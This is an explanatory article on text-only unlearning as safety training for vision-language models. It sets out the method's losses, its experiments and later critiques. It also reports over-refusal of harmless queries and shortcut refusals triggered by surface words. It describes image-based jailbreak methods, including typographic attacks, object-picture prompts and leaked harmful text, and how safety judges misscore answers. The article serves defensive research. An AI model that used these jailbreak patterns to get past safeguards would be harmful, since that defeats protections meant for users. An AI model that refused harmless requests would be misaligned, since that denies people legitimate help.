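# Textual unlearning as cross-modal safety alignment for vision-language models

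## How text-only unlearning is applied to a vision-language model

Textual unlearning is a form of safety training for vision-language models (VLMs), systems that take an image and text as input and answer in text. Developers train only the language model inside the VLM, on text alone, to make harmful answers less likely without changing its other behaviour. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues reported in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (2024) that this training also makes a VLM resist jailbreaks delivered through images. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. In their tests, text-only unlearning worked better than unlearning on image-text pairs and took about a sixth of the time.

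The group, at the University of California, Riverside, first released the work as a preprint in May 2024, titled *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment: Is textual unlearning all you need?* The version published in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, has a new title and adds a seventh dataset, two more models and a section on limitations. A revised preprint from October 2025 uses the EMNLP title.

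### Why images weaken a safety-trained model

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projection layer maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model takes the result together with the user's text and writes the answer. In the notation of Chakraborty and colleagues, with x_I for the image, e_T for the embedded text and y for the answer:

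e_I = V(x_I)  e_IT = P(e_I)  y = L(e_T, e_IT)

Here V is the encoder, P is the projection layer and L is the language model. LLaVA-1.5, the main open model in the experiments, combines the encoder CLIP with a small two-layer projector and, in its 7-billion-parameter version, the language model Vicuna.

The language model has often gone through safety training before developers attach an encoder to it. One common method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of desired answers to example prompts, such as refusals of harmful ones. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Both usually work on text. Developers then train the projector on captioned pictures and tune the assembled model on questions about pictures. Neither of these later training objectives has a term for refusals.

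The result is a model that may refuse a request in plain text but answer it when a picture is added. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, point out that even a blank or irrelevant picture can have this effect. They investigated whether the cause was the distance between image and text vectors inside the model. In one version of LLaVA, this distance was more than 30 times the distance among text vectors, and across a handful of open VLMs, the size of the gap correlated at 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers. A correlation over so few models is weak evidence, but they also trained projectors to narrow the gap and got safer models, which strengthens the case. The analysis of Qwen2-VL in *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that the language model has the safety knowledge but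 danger signals in the picture miss the region where it represents unsafe content, and fade further from layer to layer.

Attackers exploit the image channel in two main ways. In a perturbation attack, an algorithm uses the model's gradients to adjust noise in the picture until the model complies. Modality-based attacks don't need such noise. The attacker either shows something harmful in the picture and refers to it in bland words, or writes the harmful request inside the picture (a typographic attack). Chakraborty and colleagues designed their defence for attacks that come from the added modality, and they leave open in their limitations section whether it works against adversarial perturbations.

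Proponents of textual unlearning argue that safety training with images is hard to scale. Someone has to collect image-text examples in which the harm is spread over both inputs, and each further modality, such as audio or video, multiplies the combinations an attacker can try. Harmful text is already available in large and varied datasets. They therefore proposed applying unlearning to the language model, which writes the answer whatever the user puts in. A language model that steers away from harmful content should do so whether that content came from text or an image.

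The first half of that premise is true by construction, but the second is an empirical assumption, because a picture of a weapon and the word for it may not put the language model into the same internal state. If the picture produces a weaker or shifted danger signal, text training will help only to the extent that the model still treats the input as harmful context. Models also differ in how they combine images and text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA's simple projector with a Q-Former, which compresses the picture into 32 learned vectors, and with gated cross-attention, which feeds visual information into layers throughout the language model. Later tests found that the design matters.

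### The three losses

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss on an answer y to a prompt x adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the prompt and the tokens before it:

ℓ(x, y) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means that the model would readily produce the answer. Textual unlearning combines two losses of this kind with a third that compares two models:

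- **L_harm** is the loss on a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. Training pushes it up, a procedure known as gradient ascent, and so makes that answer less likely.
- **L_refuse** is the loss on a fixed refusal, such as "I cannot assist with this", to the same harmful prompt. Training pushes it down.
- **L_keep** is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the current one on harmless prompts. It is zero when both give every next token the same probability and grows as they drift apart. Training pushes it down.

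Each step changes the weights σ of the language model as follows, with α for the learning rate:

σ ← σ − α · ∇( −0.5 · L_harm + 1 · L_refuse + 1 · L_keep )

The minus sign inside the bracket turns gradient descent into gradient ascent on the loss for the harmful answer. The encoder and the projection layer stay frozen. The general form of the objective allows each prompt to include an image. Textual unlearning uses prompts without images, while multimodal unlearning, the main comparison, includes them. In the text-only version, L_keep therefore compares the two models only on written questions, so no term directly protects the model's ability to handle harmless images.

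Yao, Xu and Liu developed most of this recipe at ByteDance Research for text-only models, in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023). They too used gradient ascent on harmful answers and a KL term on harmless prompts, but their middle term trained the model to answer harmful prompts with random, unrelated responses. They chose this because they assumed a developer who has examples of bad answers but none of good ones. They argued that blank or nonsensical output is the best one can expect under that assumption.

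Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the random response with a refusal. Yao and colleagues had already tried this in a side experiment on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. A classifier flagged 47% of the original model's answers to the training prompts as harmful. Gradient ascent with the KL term reduced that to 1%, but the answers were mostly white space. Adding a fixed refusal also gave a harmful rate of 1%, and the answers were sentences.

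The substitution also affects measurement. The Riverside group wanted meaningful answers partly because some evaluation tools depend on them. One of the group's two automatic measures counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack, even a blank one. Training the model to give a stock refusal therefore directly improves the score on that measure, apart from any real gain in safety.

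In the 2023 experiments, ordinary training on harmless question-answer pairs did not preserve normal behaviour well. Matching the original model's probabilities worked better, which is why the method includes a KL term. The harmless prompts also had to resemble the harmful ones in format. If one set is questions and the other is book text, the model can learn to tell them apart by format without learning anything about harm.

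### The settings

Chakraborty and colleagues took harmful text from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of question-answer pairs made for safety research. They took harmless text from TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yao and colleagues had paired the same two datasets. The loss weights of 0.5, 1 and 1 and the schedule of 1,000 steps with two examples each also match Yao and colleagues' settings for OPT-1.3B. Yao and colleagues had weighted the harmful term at 2 for the larger Llama 2 7B, which is closer in size to the models inside the VLMs.

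The language model is trained with QLoRA, which stores the model's weights in compressed 4-bit form, keeps them fixed, and trains small corrections alongside selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension, or rank, of 32. Only the query and value projections, two of the matrices in each attention layer, are corrected. For a 7-billion-parameter model of the Llama family, this means training roughly 17 million parameters, about a quarter of one per cent of the total. The learning rate is 0.0003.

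Because the stored weights never change, the unlearning is contained entirely in the correction, and deleting the correction would restore the original model. The term "unlearning" describes the change in behaviour better than it describes any removal of knowledge.

In 2026, Balaji and colleagues reused the loss weights and most of the other settings from the 2024 paper and reported some details it leaves out. They used the AdamW optimiser and clipped gradients at a norm of 1.0, which limits the influence of any single step.

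### One token, worked by hand

If the model gives one token in a harmful training answer a probability of 0.6, the loss on that token is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If training then lowers the probability to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6.

The strength of the first term's push on each token in the training answer depends on p, the probability the model gives that token. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token and turns these scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the token's probability minus its target, a standard result set out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The target for the answer token is 1, so its gradient is p − 1. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and the term's weight of 0.5 halves the result, so the term pushes the answer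 token's logit down with a strength of 0.5 × (1 − p).

| Probability of the harmful token | Loss | Downward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.495 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | just under 0.5 |

The downward push on a harmful token more than doubles as the token becomes rare, and it never fades. The upward push on a refusal token shrinks as the token becomes more likely, from 0.4 at a probability of 0.6 to 0.01 at 0.99, so training on it nearly stops. L_refuse and L_keep both have a minimum of zero, but the harmful term, −0.5 · L_harm, has no lower bound, so the optimiser can keep lowering it for as long as training runs.

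*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) analyzes and tests gradient ascent as the only loss. The gradient keeps a constant size even for an example the model has already unlearned, so the weights can diverge at a steady rate. In the experiment, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's usefulness fell quickly to zero. Yao and colleagues saw a similar result after about 1,000 batches of plain ascent, when their model wrote nonsense in reply to both harmful and harmless prompts.

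Stopping early does not solve the problem. In the reported runs, the loss on harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, far above the values in the table, but the model kept giving harmful replies until around 1,000 batches. This is probably because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways, and making one wording nearly impossible leaves the others available. The developer therefore has to continue training long after the loss looks extreme, and something else must keep the model working in the meantime.

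Textual unlearning combines gradient ascent with a KL term and a refusal term. The KL term has no effect at the first step, when the current model and the original are identical, but it pulls the model back harder as the two diverge. The refusal term specifies where the probability removed by ascent should go, which ascent alone does not. When ascent lowers one logit, it raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the extreme form of this the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely output moves probability from nearly all the others to the single most likely one. If that output is white space, the model gives blank answers, which would be consistent with those seen in 2023. If the refusal term has already made "I" the most likely first token, the same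 effect should strengthen the refusal.

None of this guarantees a balance, which depends on the loss weights, the learning rate and the number of steps. The limit of 1,000 steps helps limit the effect of the first term. In a later test, one model showed a marked loss of ability after the same kind of training.

### Why it might generalise better than fine-tuning

The SFT baseline that Chakraborty and colleagues ran has no ascent or KL term. They trained VLMs on image-text data to give the fixed refusal to harmful prompts and to reproduce the original model's answers to harmless ones. They use the logits to explain why unlearning should carry over better to unseen attacks. SFT forces the model from its default answer straight to a refusal that may be far from it. They suppose that this abrupt change is difficult, and that the model makes it by memorising particular prompts together with their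 target answer. In unlearning, the ascent term requires only movement away from the harmful answer, in any direction, which is easier. This leaves the refusal term less distance to cover, and the model "learns more and memorizes less". Every update applies all the terms at once, so these are not separate stages of training.

They also describe a failure they call context contamination, in which an attack gets an SFT-trained model to produce a few harmful tokens, which become part of the context and lead the model to produce more. An unlearned model can often stop mid-answer. The loss formulas suggest a possible reason. L_harm covers every token of the harmful answer, each in the context of the harmful tokens before it, so the model is repeatedly trained not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. SFT on refusals includes no such training. However, the formulas do not explain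 why the model should switch to a refusal in particular, because L_refuse applies only from the start of an answer and the model would have to generalise from there.

All of this remains a hypothesis. The paper supports it with only a few sample answers, and the clearest are two replies to the same request about objects in a picture. The SFT-trained model goes on to give instructions, while the unlearned model starts as if to comply but refuses by the end of the sentence. The researchers didn't track logits during training or test for memorisation. They also didn't count how often each model recovers from a harmful opening, which they could have done by supplying the first few tokens and letting the model continue.

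The outcome comparisons do not isolate the mechanism either. Unlearning stopped more attacks than SFT when both used the same typographic images, but the two runs differed in the KL term as well as in the gradient ascent. SFT on a more varied set of attacks did far better than SFT on the narrow set, so data coverage could explain part of what the paper attributes to the loss. The paper also cites earlier work on text-only models, in which Yao and colleagues found a harmful rate of 38% on unseen prompts after SFT and 7% after ascent with random responses. But that SFT was the opening stage of an RLHF pipeline, with different target answers. The most direct control would be SFT on text alone, with the same harmful questions and the same refusal, but the paper gives no results for it.

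## What the original experiments measured

Chakraborty and colleagues ran their main experiments on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. The newer model uses Mistral as its language model in place of Vicuna. They compared five versions of each:

- the original model
- textual unlearning on PKU-SafeRLHF
- multimodal unlearning on FigStep
- multimodal SFT on FigStep
- multimodal SFT on JailbreakV

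FigStep is a set of typographic attacks covering 500 harmful requests on ten topics. Each picture shows a titled, numbered list with empty items, and the accompanying text is a request to fill them in. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 28,000 attacks, of which 8,000 place the harmful content in the picture, some of them in FigStep's format. The other 20,000 pair each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts written for text-only models with four pictures: a blank, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a generated image on the topic. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to about 60% of these text jailbreaks, whichever kind of picture came with them, and to between 6.5% and 20% of the image-based attacks.

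All three image-text versions took their harmless examples from VQA-v2, a collection of questions about pictures, each answered in a word or phrase. Gradient ascent also needs harmful answers, which FigStep does not supply, so the researchers used the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies to the FigStep prompts. Human raters later judged only about 54% of a sample of these replies harmful. The paper mentions no filtering. If there was none, much of the text that the ascent term made less likely in the multimodal run was harmless.

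The researchers tested every version on held-out questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two sets of image-text attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces, which three of the researchers had built earlier, combines pictures of objects such as weapons or drugs with instructions that call them only "the objects in the image". The other set, miniJailbreakV, is a small selection from JailbreakV whose items are numbered 0 to 279 on the dataset's page, *JailBreakV 28K*.

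### Three ways to judge an answer

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack inputs that get a harmful answer, so it depends on what counts as harmful. Llama Guard ASR counts every answer that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labels unsafe. Target-string ASR counts every answer without a listed refusal phrase such as "I cannot assist". For a smaller sample, three volunteers read shuffled answers without knowing which version had produced them and marked each one 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless or 0.5 if unsure.

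Chakraborty and colleagues give an example of each automatic method mislabeling an answer. An unlearned model sometimes reads out the harmful title in a picture and then stops. Llama Guard labels that answer unsafe, although the attacker has learned nothing. String matching counts "This is an unlawful task" as a successful attack because the phrase is not on its list of refusals.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) measured such errors on 300 prompts and answers from text-only models. They treated the majority vote of three experts as correct. String matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time and counted 64.2% of the harmless answers as successful attacks, while the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful answers.

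Errors of this kind matter most when two scores are close. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same answers from two Llama models. Under one attack, human labels gave the models similar ASRs, 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge scored the second model as significantly more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. Another scored the first model higher, at 4.4% against 1.9%, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All eight judges agreed on which of two attacks was stronger, by margins of at least 58 points. Automatic scores are therefore fairly reliable for large drops in ASR, but not for differences of a few points.

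### Attack success

The table gives the automatic scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B in per cent, with Llama Guard ASR before the slash and target-string ASR after it.

| Version | PKU-SafeRLHF test (text) | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.22 / 48.44 | 75.69 / 90.97 | 37.5 / 66.43 |
| Textual unlearning | 6.0 / 3.56 | 7.52 / 7.97 | 1.79 / 5.07 |
| Multimodal unlearning, FigStep | 11.11 / 31.56 | 28.47 / 43.75 | 21.03 / 33.38 |
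| SFT, FigStep | 15.11 / 43.33 | 61.11 / 89.58 | 38.22 / 58.57 |
| SFT, JailbreakV | 9.78 / 24.44 | 7.86 / 8.33 | 6.79 / 0.0 |

Textual unlearning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on Jailbreak in Pieces by about 90% on both the Llama Guard and target-string measures, though the training used no images. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on FigStep lowered the Llama Guard ASR by about 15 points and barely changed the target-string ASR. Multimodal unlearning on the same FigStep data reduced ASR more than SFT did, but less than textual unlearning. The researchers take this as evidence that unlearning generalises better than SFT.

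SFT on JailbreakV nearly matches textual unlearning. Most of the percentages for Jailbreak in Pieces are whole multiples of 1/144, which suggests a test of 144 inputs. If so, the Llama Guard scores of 7.52% and 7.86% differ by less than one answer. On miniJailbreakV, textual unlearning has the lower Llama Guard ASR, but SFT has the lower target-string ASR, with a refusal phrase in every SFT answer.

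SFT had an advantage over textual unlearning on JailbreakV because its training data came from the same collection. The researchers removed the test items from that data, but each text jailbreak in JailbreakV appears with four different pictures, so the same text could have remained in training with another picture. Textual unlearning's clearest lead over SFT on JailbreakV was on the PKU-SafeRLHF questions, but there it had the advantage, because it had trained on other questions from that dataset.

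The results for LLaVA-1.6-7B follow the same order. On Jailbreak in Pieces, textual unlearning reduced the ASR from 54.86% to 2.08% by Llama Guard and from 68.06% to 1.39% by string matching. The ASR was 4.85% and 7.45% after SFT on JailbreakV, and 26.84% and 40.29% after multimodal unlearning. On miniJailbreakV, it was 1.57% and 4.86% after textual unlearning, and 5.28% and 0.0% after SFT on JailbreakV, so which of these two methods has the lower ASR again depends on the measure.

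An appendix reports results for two more models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, textual unlearning reduced the ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces from 65.97% to 2.78% by Llama Guard and from 84.03% to 2.78% by string matching. On miniJailbreakV, both measures fell to 0.36%, or one answer in 280. In InstructBLIP-7B, which connects its image encoder through a Q-Former, the ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces fell from 31.02% to 4.66% by Llama Guard and from 42.48% to 5.98% by string matching. These results extend the main effect to a larger model and a different connector, but not the comparison between methods, because the researchers report only the original and unlearned versions of each model. They also give no utility scores for these two models, and no spread over repeated training runs for any of the four.

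### What the volunteers found

The volunteers confirmed that textual unlearning reduced harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They judged 92.00% of its answers to Jailbreak in Pieces harmful before unlearning and 7.69% after. The rate fell from 46.15% to 1.92% on the PKU-SafeRLHF questions, and from 53.84% to 5.7% on FigStep. Multimodal unlearning did slightly better on FigStep, at 4.61%, but its training data included FigStep, which the researchers considered too small to split into training and test sets.

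The volunteers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), but the sample was small. Each volunteer rated 252 outputs, or about 17 for each combination of version and test if the researchers spread them evenly. One answer then moves a score by about six points. The fall from 92.00% to 7.69% means roughly sixteen harmful answers became one, which is convincing even at this sample size. SFT on JailbreakV scored 19.2% on the same test, or about three harmful answers, and chance could easily produce the difference between three and one.

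The methods also differ less in the human ratings. On Jailbreak in Pieces, the ASR for multimodal unlearning is 21 points higher than for textual unlearning by Llama Guard and 36 points higher by target-string matching. In the volunteers' ratings the gap is about 8 points (16.15% against 7.69%), or one or two answers. On FigStep, SFT looks nearly useless by string matching, with an ASR of 89.58%, but the volunteers judged only 32.69% of its answers harmful. One reason may be that the SFT model often kept writing without refusing but produced less relevant text, as in one of the paper's sample answers. An automatic judge can count such text as a successful attack even when a human reader sees little harm in it.

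### Training cost

On a single L4, a modest data-centre GPU, textual unlearning of LLaVA-1.5-7B took 2.21 hours and image-text unlearning took between 13.68 and 14.71 hours. The times for LLaVA-1.6-7B were almost the same. The researchers estimated that a text run emitted 67.2 grams of CO2 equivalent and an image-text run emitted 427.8 grams, assuming 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

The ratio is about six, but the absolute saving is about 12 GPU-hours and 0.9 kilowatt-hours per model, which is trivial for anyone who trains VLMs. Not having to collect image-text attacks may matter more. Chakraborty and colleagues also stress this benefit, but their experiments don't measure it because all the versions trained on existing datasets.

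### Ordinary abilities

The researchers checked whether the safety training had damaged the models by measuring accuracy on VQA-v2 and scoring longer answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They also checked for repetition by calculating the share of distinct tokens in each answer.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQA-v2 accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA test reward | LLaVA-Instruct reward |
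|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.17 | 0.49 | −0.31 |
| Textual unlearning | 68.54 | 0.31 | −0.48 |
| Multimodal unlearning, FigStep | 66.44 | 0.25 | −0.54 |
| SFT, FigStep | 67.89 | 0.55 | −0.32 |
| SFT, JailbreakV | 68.45 | 0.27 | −0.47 |

Textual unlearning left VQA-v2 accuracy intact, although its KL term compared the models on text-only questions. Multimodal unlearning lowered it by almost two points, even though its harmless examples came from VQA-v2.

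Reward scores fell on both TruthfulQA and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures that call for longer answers. The paper describes this result as preserved helpfulness. Reward scores have no natural unit, but developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, so the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that one answer is preferred. If that applies here, a fall of 0.18 means that people would prefer the original model's answer about 54% of the time. The loss is small, but it appears on both tests of longer answers, and VQA-v2 would not reveal it because a model can answer those questions in a word. LLaVA-1.6-7B's scores fell less. Its VQA-v2 accuracy went from 75.65% to 75.54% and its TruthfulQA reward from 1.25 to 1.2, while its LLaVA-Instruct reward stayed at 0.96.

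None of these tests measures how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a safety question about a knife in a picture. A model that refused everything near a dangerous topic would score very well on all the attack tests and could still do well on VQA-v2. Other safety training has increased such refusals. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result that fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard, an image-text safety dataset, raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 95%. That training was not unlearning, so the figure doesn't estimate what happened to LLaVA, but the 2024 tests could have missed an increase that large.

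### Text, or better coverage?

The main comparison, between textual and multimodal unlearning, showed no benefit from adding images. But the two runs also differed in coverage. The text run used a broad collection of harmful questions and answers, while the image-text run used 500 requests in one fixed format.

Arranging the Llama Guard scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on Jailbreak in Pieces by method and training data makes the gaps in the experimental design easier to see.

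| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | FigStep (image-text) | JailbreakV (image-text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no result | 61.11 | 7.86 |
| Unlearning | 7.52 | 28.47 | no result |

Switching the SFT data from FigStep to JailbreakV reduced the ASR by 53 points without changing the modality. Switching from SFT to unlearning on FigStep reduced it by 33 points. The choice of data therefore made more difference than the choice of method, but the researchers never ran multimodal unlearning on JailbreakV, the broader dataset. If multimodal unlearning had improved as much as SFT did, it would have matched or beaten textual unlearning.

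FigStep was also a poor choice of harmful data to pair with VQA-v2. In the multimodal run, every harmful example was a picture of a numbered list, and every harmless one was a short question about an ordinary picture. Yao and colleagues had warned that a model can learn to separate harmful from harmless examples by format alone. Here, a model could satisfy all three losses by refusing to fill in lists, which would explain why multimodal unlearning did so well on FigStep and much less well on attacks with pictures of objects.

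The other empty cell is for SFT on text alone, although the researchers list "textual SFT" among the settings whose outputs the volunteers rated. Without those scores, the experiments can't show whether the good result for textual unlearning comes from gradient ascent, the KL term or simply training on varied harmful text. The near tie with SFT on JailbreakV makes the last explanation hard to dismiss, particularly because most of JailbreakV consists of text jailbreaks with pictures attached. A later study by others supplied the missing baseline.

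Chakraborty and colleagues partly accept this reading. They attribute the weaker result of multimodal unlearning to limited coverage in the image-text data, and they conclude that the range of harms in a dataset matters more than whether it includes images. The first preprint, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), went further and predicted that any gain from multimodal data would be negligible compared with the resources it would require. The published conclusion omits this prediction, and neither version tests it. A test would need to keep the harmful content fixed while changing the modality, for example by turning the PKU-SafeRLHF questions into typographic pictures.

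According to the limitations section, the image-text attack sets are narrower than the text data and may bias the results. Larger models trained at full precision might also behave differently, since the experiments used QLoRA and mostly small models, with 7 billion parameters in the language model. The method needs access to the weights, so the researchers tested only open models. They did not test other modalities, such as voice, or adversarial perturbations.

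## Whether the tests need the image, and what the model loses

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a simpler explanation in *VLSBench* for why text-only training protects against image attacks: in many of the tests, the text of the query already reveals the harm. The group, from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University, also reran textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B and added the text-only SFT baseline missing from the 2024 experiments. Their unlearned model resisted nearly all the attacks but could no longer answer ordinary questions about pictures.

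### Visual leakage

Hu and colleagues call the flaw visual safety information leakage, or visual leakage for short. Let J be a safety judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, T the text and I the image. An unsafe pair has leakage if the judge reaches the same verdict without the image:

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

A user might send a photograph of a box of fireworks and ask, "How do I set these fireworks off indoors?" The text alone is unsafe, so a model can refuse without looking at the picture. If the user instead asks, "How can I use these to brighten up my living room?", the text alone is harmless, because "these" could be cushions. The model has to recognise the fireworks and connect them with the question. Text-only safety training directly covers only the first question.

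The researchers measured leakage with Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, a version of the classifier that accepts images. They counted the pairs it labelled unsafe, then the pairs it labelled unsafe both with and without the image.

| Benchmark | Pair unsafe (%) | Pair and text alone both unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV, plain requests | 65.36 | 65.00 |
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91 | 30.00 |
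| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 |

These percentages correspond to 183 and 182 pairs in JailbreakV's 280-item test set, so removing the image changed the verdict on one unsafe pair.

This measure works only if the judge detects dangers that only the picture shows. If it misses one, it labels the pair safe, and the pair drops out of both columns. The judge labelled 35% of the JailbreakV pairs and 69% of the HarmBench pairs safe, although both benchmarks consist of harmful requests. Some of these pairs may be ones that need the image. When the researchers repeated the measurement with GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the two columns reached 4.95 points. Leakage is still common by that estimate, but the figure of under one point is probably too low.

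The SafeBench result also doesn't apply to the FigStep attack, although the two use the same 500 requests. FigStep's text is always the same neutral instruction, but in the SafeBench examples that Hu and colleagues print, the text repeats the request. The percentages also suggest that the SafeBench text varied. If it were one fixed sentence, a judge would normally give it the same verdict every time, and the second column would be either zero or equal to the first.

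### Text-only fine-tuning does as well

For the rerun, the researchers filtered their training text from SafeRLHF, the family of data the Riverside group had used. They tested each model on JailbreakV's plain requests and their jailbreak versions. The safety rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 8B labelled safe, which equals 100% minus the ASR.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Average |
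|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.29 | 42.85 | 51.07 |
| Textual unlearning | 100 | 90.35 | 95.18 |
| Text-only SFT | 98.21 | 93.21 | 95.75 |
| Text-only DPO | 94.21 | 85.93 | 90.07 |
| Multimodal SFT | 97.85 | 66.07 | 81.93 |
| Multimodal DPO | 98.21 | 96.07 | 97.14 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The multimodal DPO model was trained on 30,000 such pairs of answers to image-text queries, and the multimodal SFT model on the much smaller VLGuard dataset.

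Text-only SFT and textual unlearning differ by about three answers in 560. SFT has no gradient ascent, so on this test, training on harmful questions with safe answers is enough to produce the effect. This weakens Chakraborty and colleagues' explanation that ascent makes the model learn more and memorise less. Because a simpler method achieves nearly the same result, the finding strengthens their practical advice to collect varied harmful text.

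Multimodal SFT falls behind only on the jailbreaks. Most of these were written for text-only models, so unsurprisingly, text training works well against them. The gap is larger in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where text-only SFT reached a safety rate of 100% on the jailbreaks and multimodal SFT reached 62.86%.

### A benchmark with harmless text

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to remove the leakage. GPT-4o wrote some of the initial harmful queries from a list of dangerous objects and situations, along with descriptions of matching pictures. Another model wrote the rest about existing images. GPT-4o then rewrote each query to take out the harmful wording but keep the meaning, and filtered out failures. An image generator produced the missing pictures, and a second model checked them against the descriptions. After a final filter and a manual review, 2,241 query-image pairs remained, in categories such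 as violence, self-harm and privacy.

GPT-4o also judged the answers. The safety rate on VLSBench counts both refusals and answers that warn the user about the danger.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.60 | 8.65 | 13.77 |
| Text-only Safe Unlearning | 11.72 | – | – |
| Text-only SFT | 13.99 | 14.71 | 67.42 |
| Text-only DPO | 13.99 | – | – |
| Multimodal SFT | 21.26 | 28.03 | 78.39 |
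| Multimodal DPO | 27.01 | – | – |

The researchers did not score textual unlearning itself on VLSBench. The nearest substitute is Safe Unlearning, a variant that uses a different loss on harmful answers. It did slightly worse than text-only SFT.

Hu and colleagues conclude that text training is enough when the text leaks the harm and that multimodal training is preferable when it doesn't. The LLaVA results fit this conclusion, although even the best trained LLaVA model, which used reinforcement learning on image-text preferences, reached a safety rate of only 35.47%. The Qwen2-VL result fits less well, because text-only SFT raised the safety rate by 54 points on pairs with harmless text, more than four fifths of the gain from multimodal SFT. Safety training in text can evidently transfer to images without leakage, at least in a stronger model. However, most of the gain came from warnings,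 and VLSBench has no harmless pairs, so it can't test whether the model had started to warn about everything.

The low LLaVA scores, too, are only partly due to modality. In a side experiment with 200 pairs, the researchers replaced each picture with a written caption and gave the result to two text-only models. Qwen2.5-7B answered safely 22.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 33.5%, so both usually missed the danger even when the scene was described in words. VLSBench is hard partly because a model must infer a harmful purpose from an innocent question and a scene, a skill that ordinary text safety data may not teach.

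Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 6.6% to 44.5% on a subset of 500 pairs, higher than any of the training methods scored on the full benchmark. The untrained model could apparently recognise many of the dangers when instructed to look for them.

### The attacks that leakage does not explain

Textual unlearning also did well on Jailbreak in Pieces, where the dangerous objects appear only in the picture. Hu and colleagues did not measure leakage on that test. One sample prompt asks the model to identify the objects and explain how to make them, which would be harmless if the picture showed a chair. In two sample replies that Chakraborty and colleagues print, the unlearned model names the drug-related objects in the picture and then declines to help, so it had processed the image.

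Other prompts in the same test are suspicious even without the image. One asks how to get "the objects in the image" onto a plane without anyone noticing, which a model could refuse whatever the picture showed. A simple control would check whether refusals depend on the image by giving the unlearned model the same prompts with pictures of harmless objects. If it refused to explain how to make a chair, the low ASR would be little evidence that it understands pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues report no such test.

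The FigStep attack also needs the image, because its instruction is neutral. The volunteers in the 2024 study saw a large drop in harmful answers to it too, and Balaji and colleagues later reported an ASR near zero on typographic attacks. But these images contain written words, so they are a weaker test of transfer from text than photographs are.

### Refusals triggered by surface words

A model can also refuse because of wording that has nothing to do with harm. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, traced such refusals to the VLGuard dataset, where more than 80% of harmless queries begin with "what", while "share" occurs only in harmful ones. After SFT on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 0.23% of the dataset's harmful queries. Rephrasing each query once to begin with "What" raised the rate to 24.66%, while paraphrases without that opening had little effect. The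 model also refused 4.48% of harmless queries as written and 91.76% when they were changed to begin with "Share".

The researchers then replaced SFT with two forms of unlearning. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of unwanted outputs with a gentler loss than gradient ascent. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal representation of harmful inputs towards a random vector. After the same rephrasings, the NPO model gave unsafe answers 6.99% of the time and refused 11.69% of harmless queries. The figures for RMU were 5.06% and 7.56%. Accuracy on VQA-v2 fell by one to two points.

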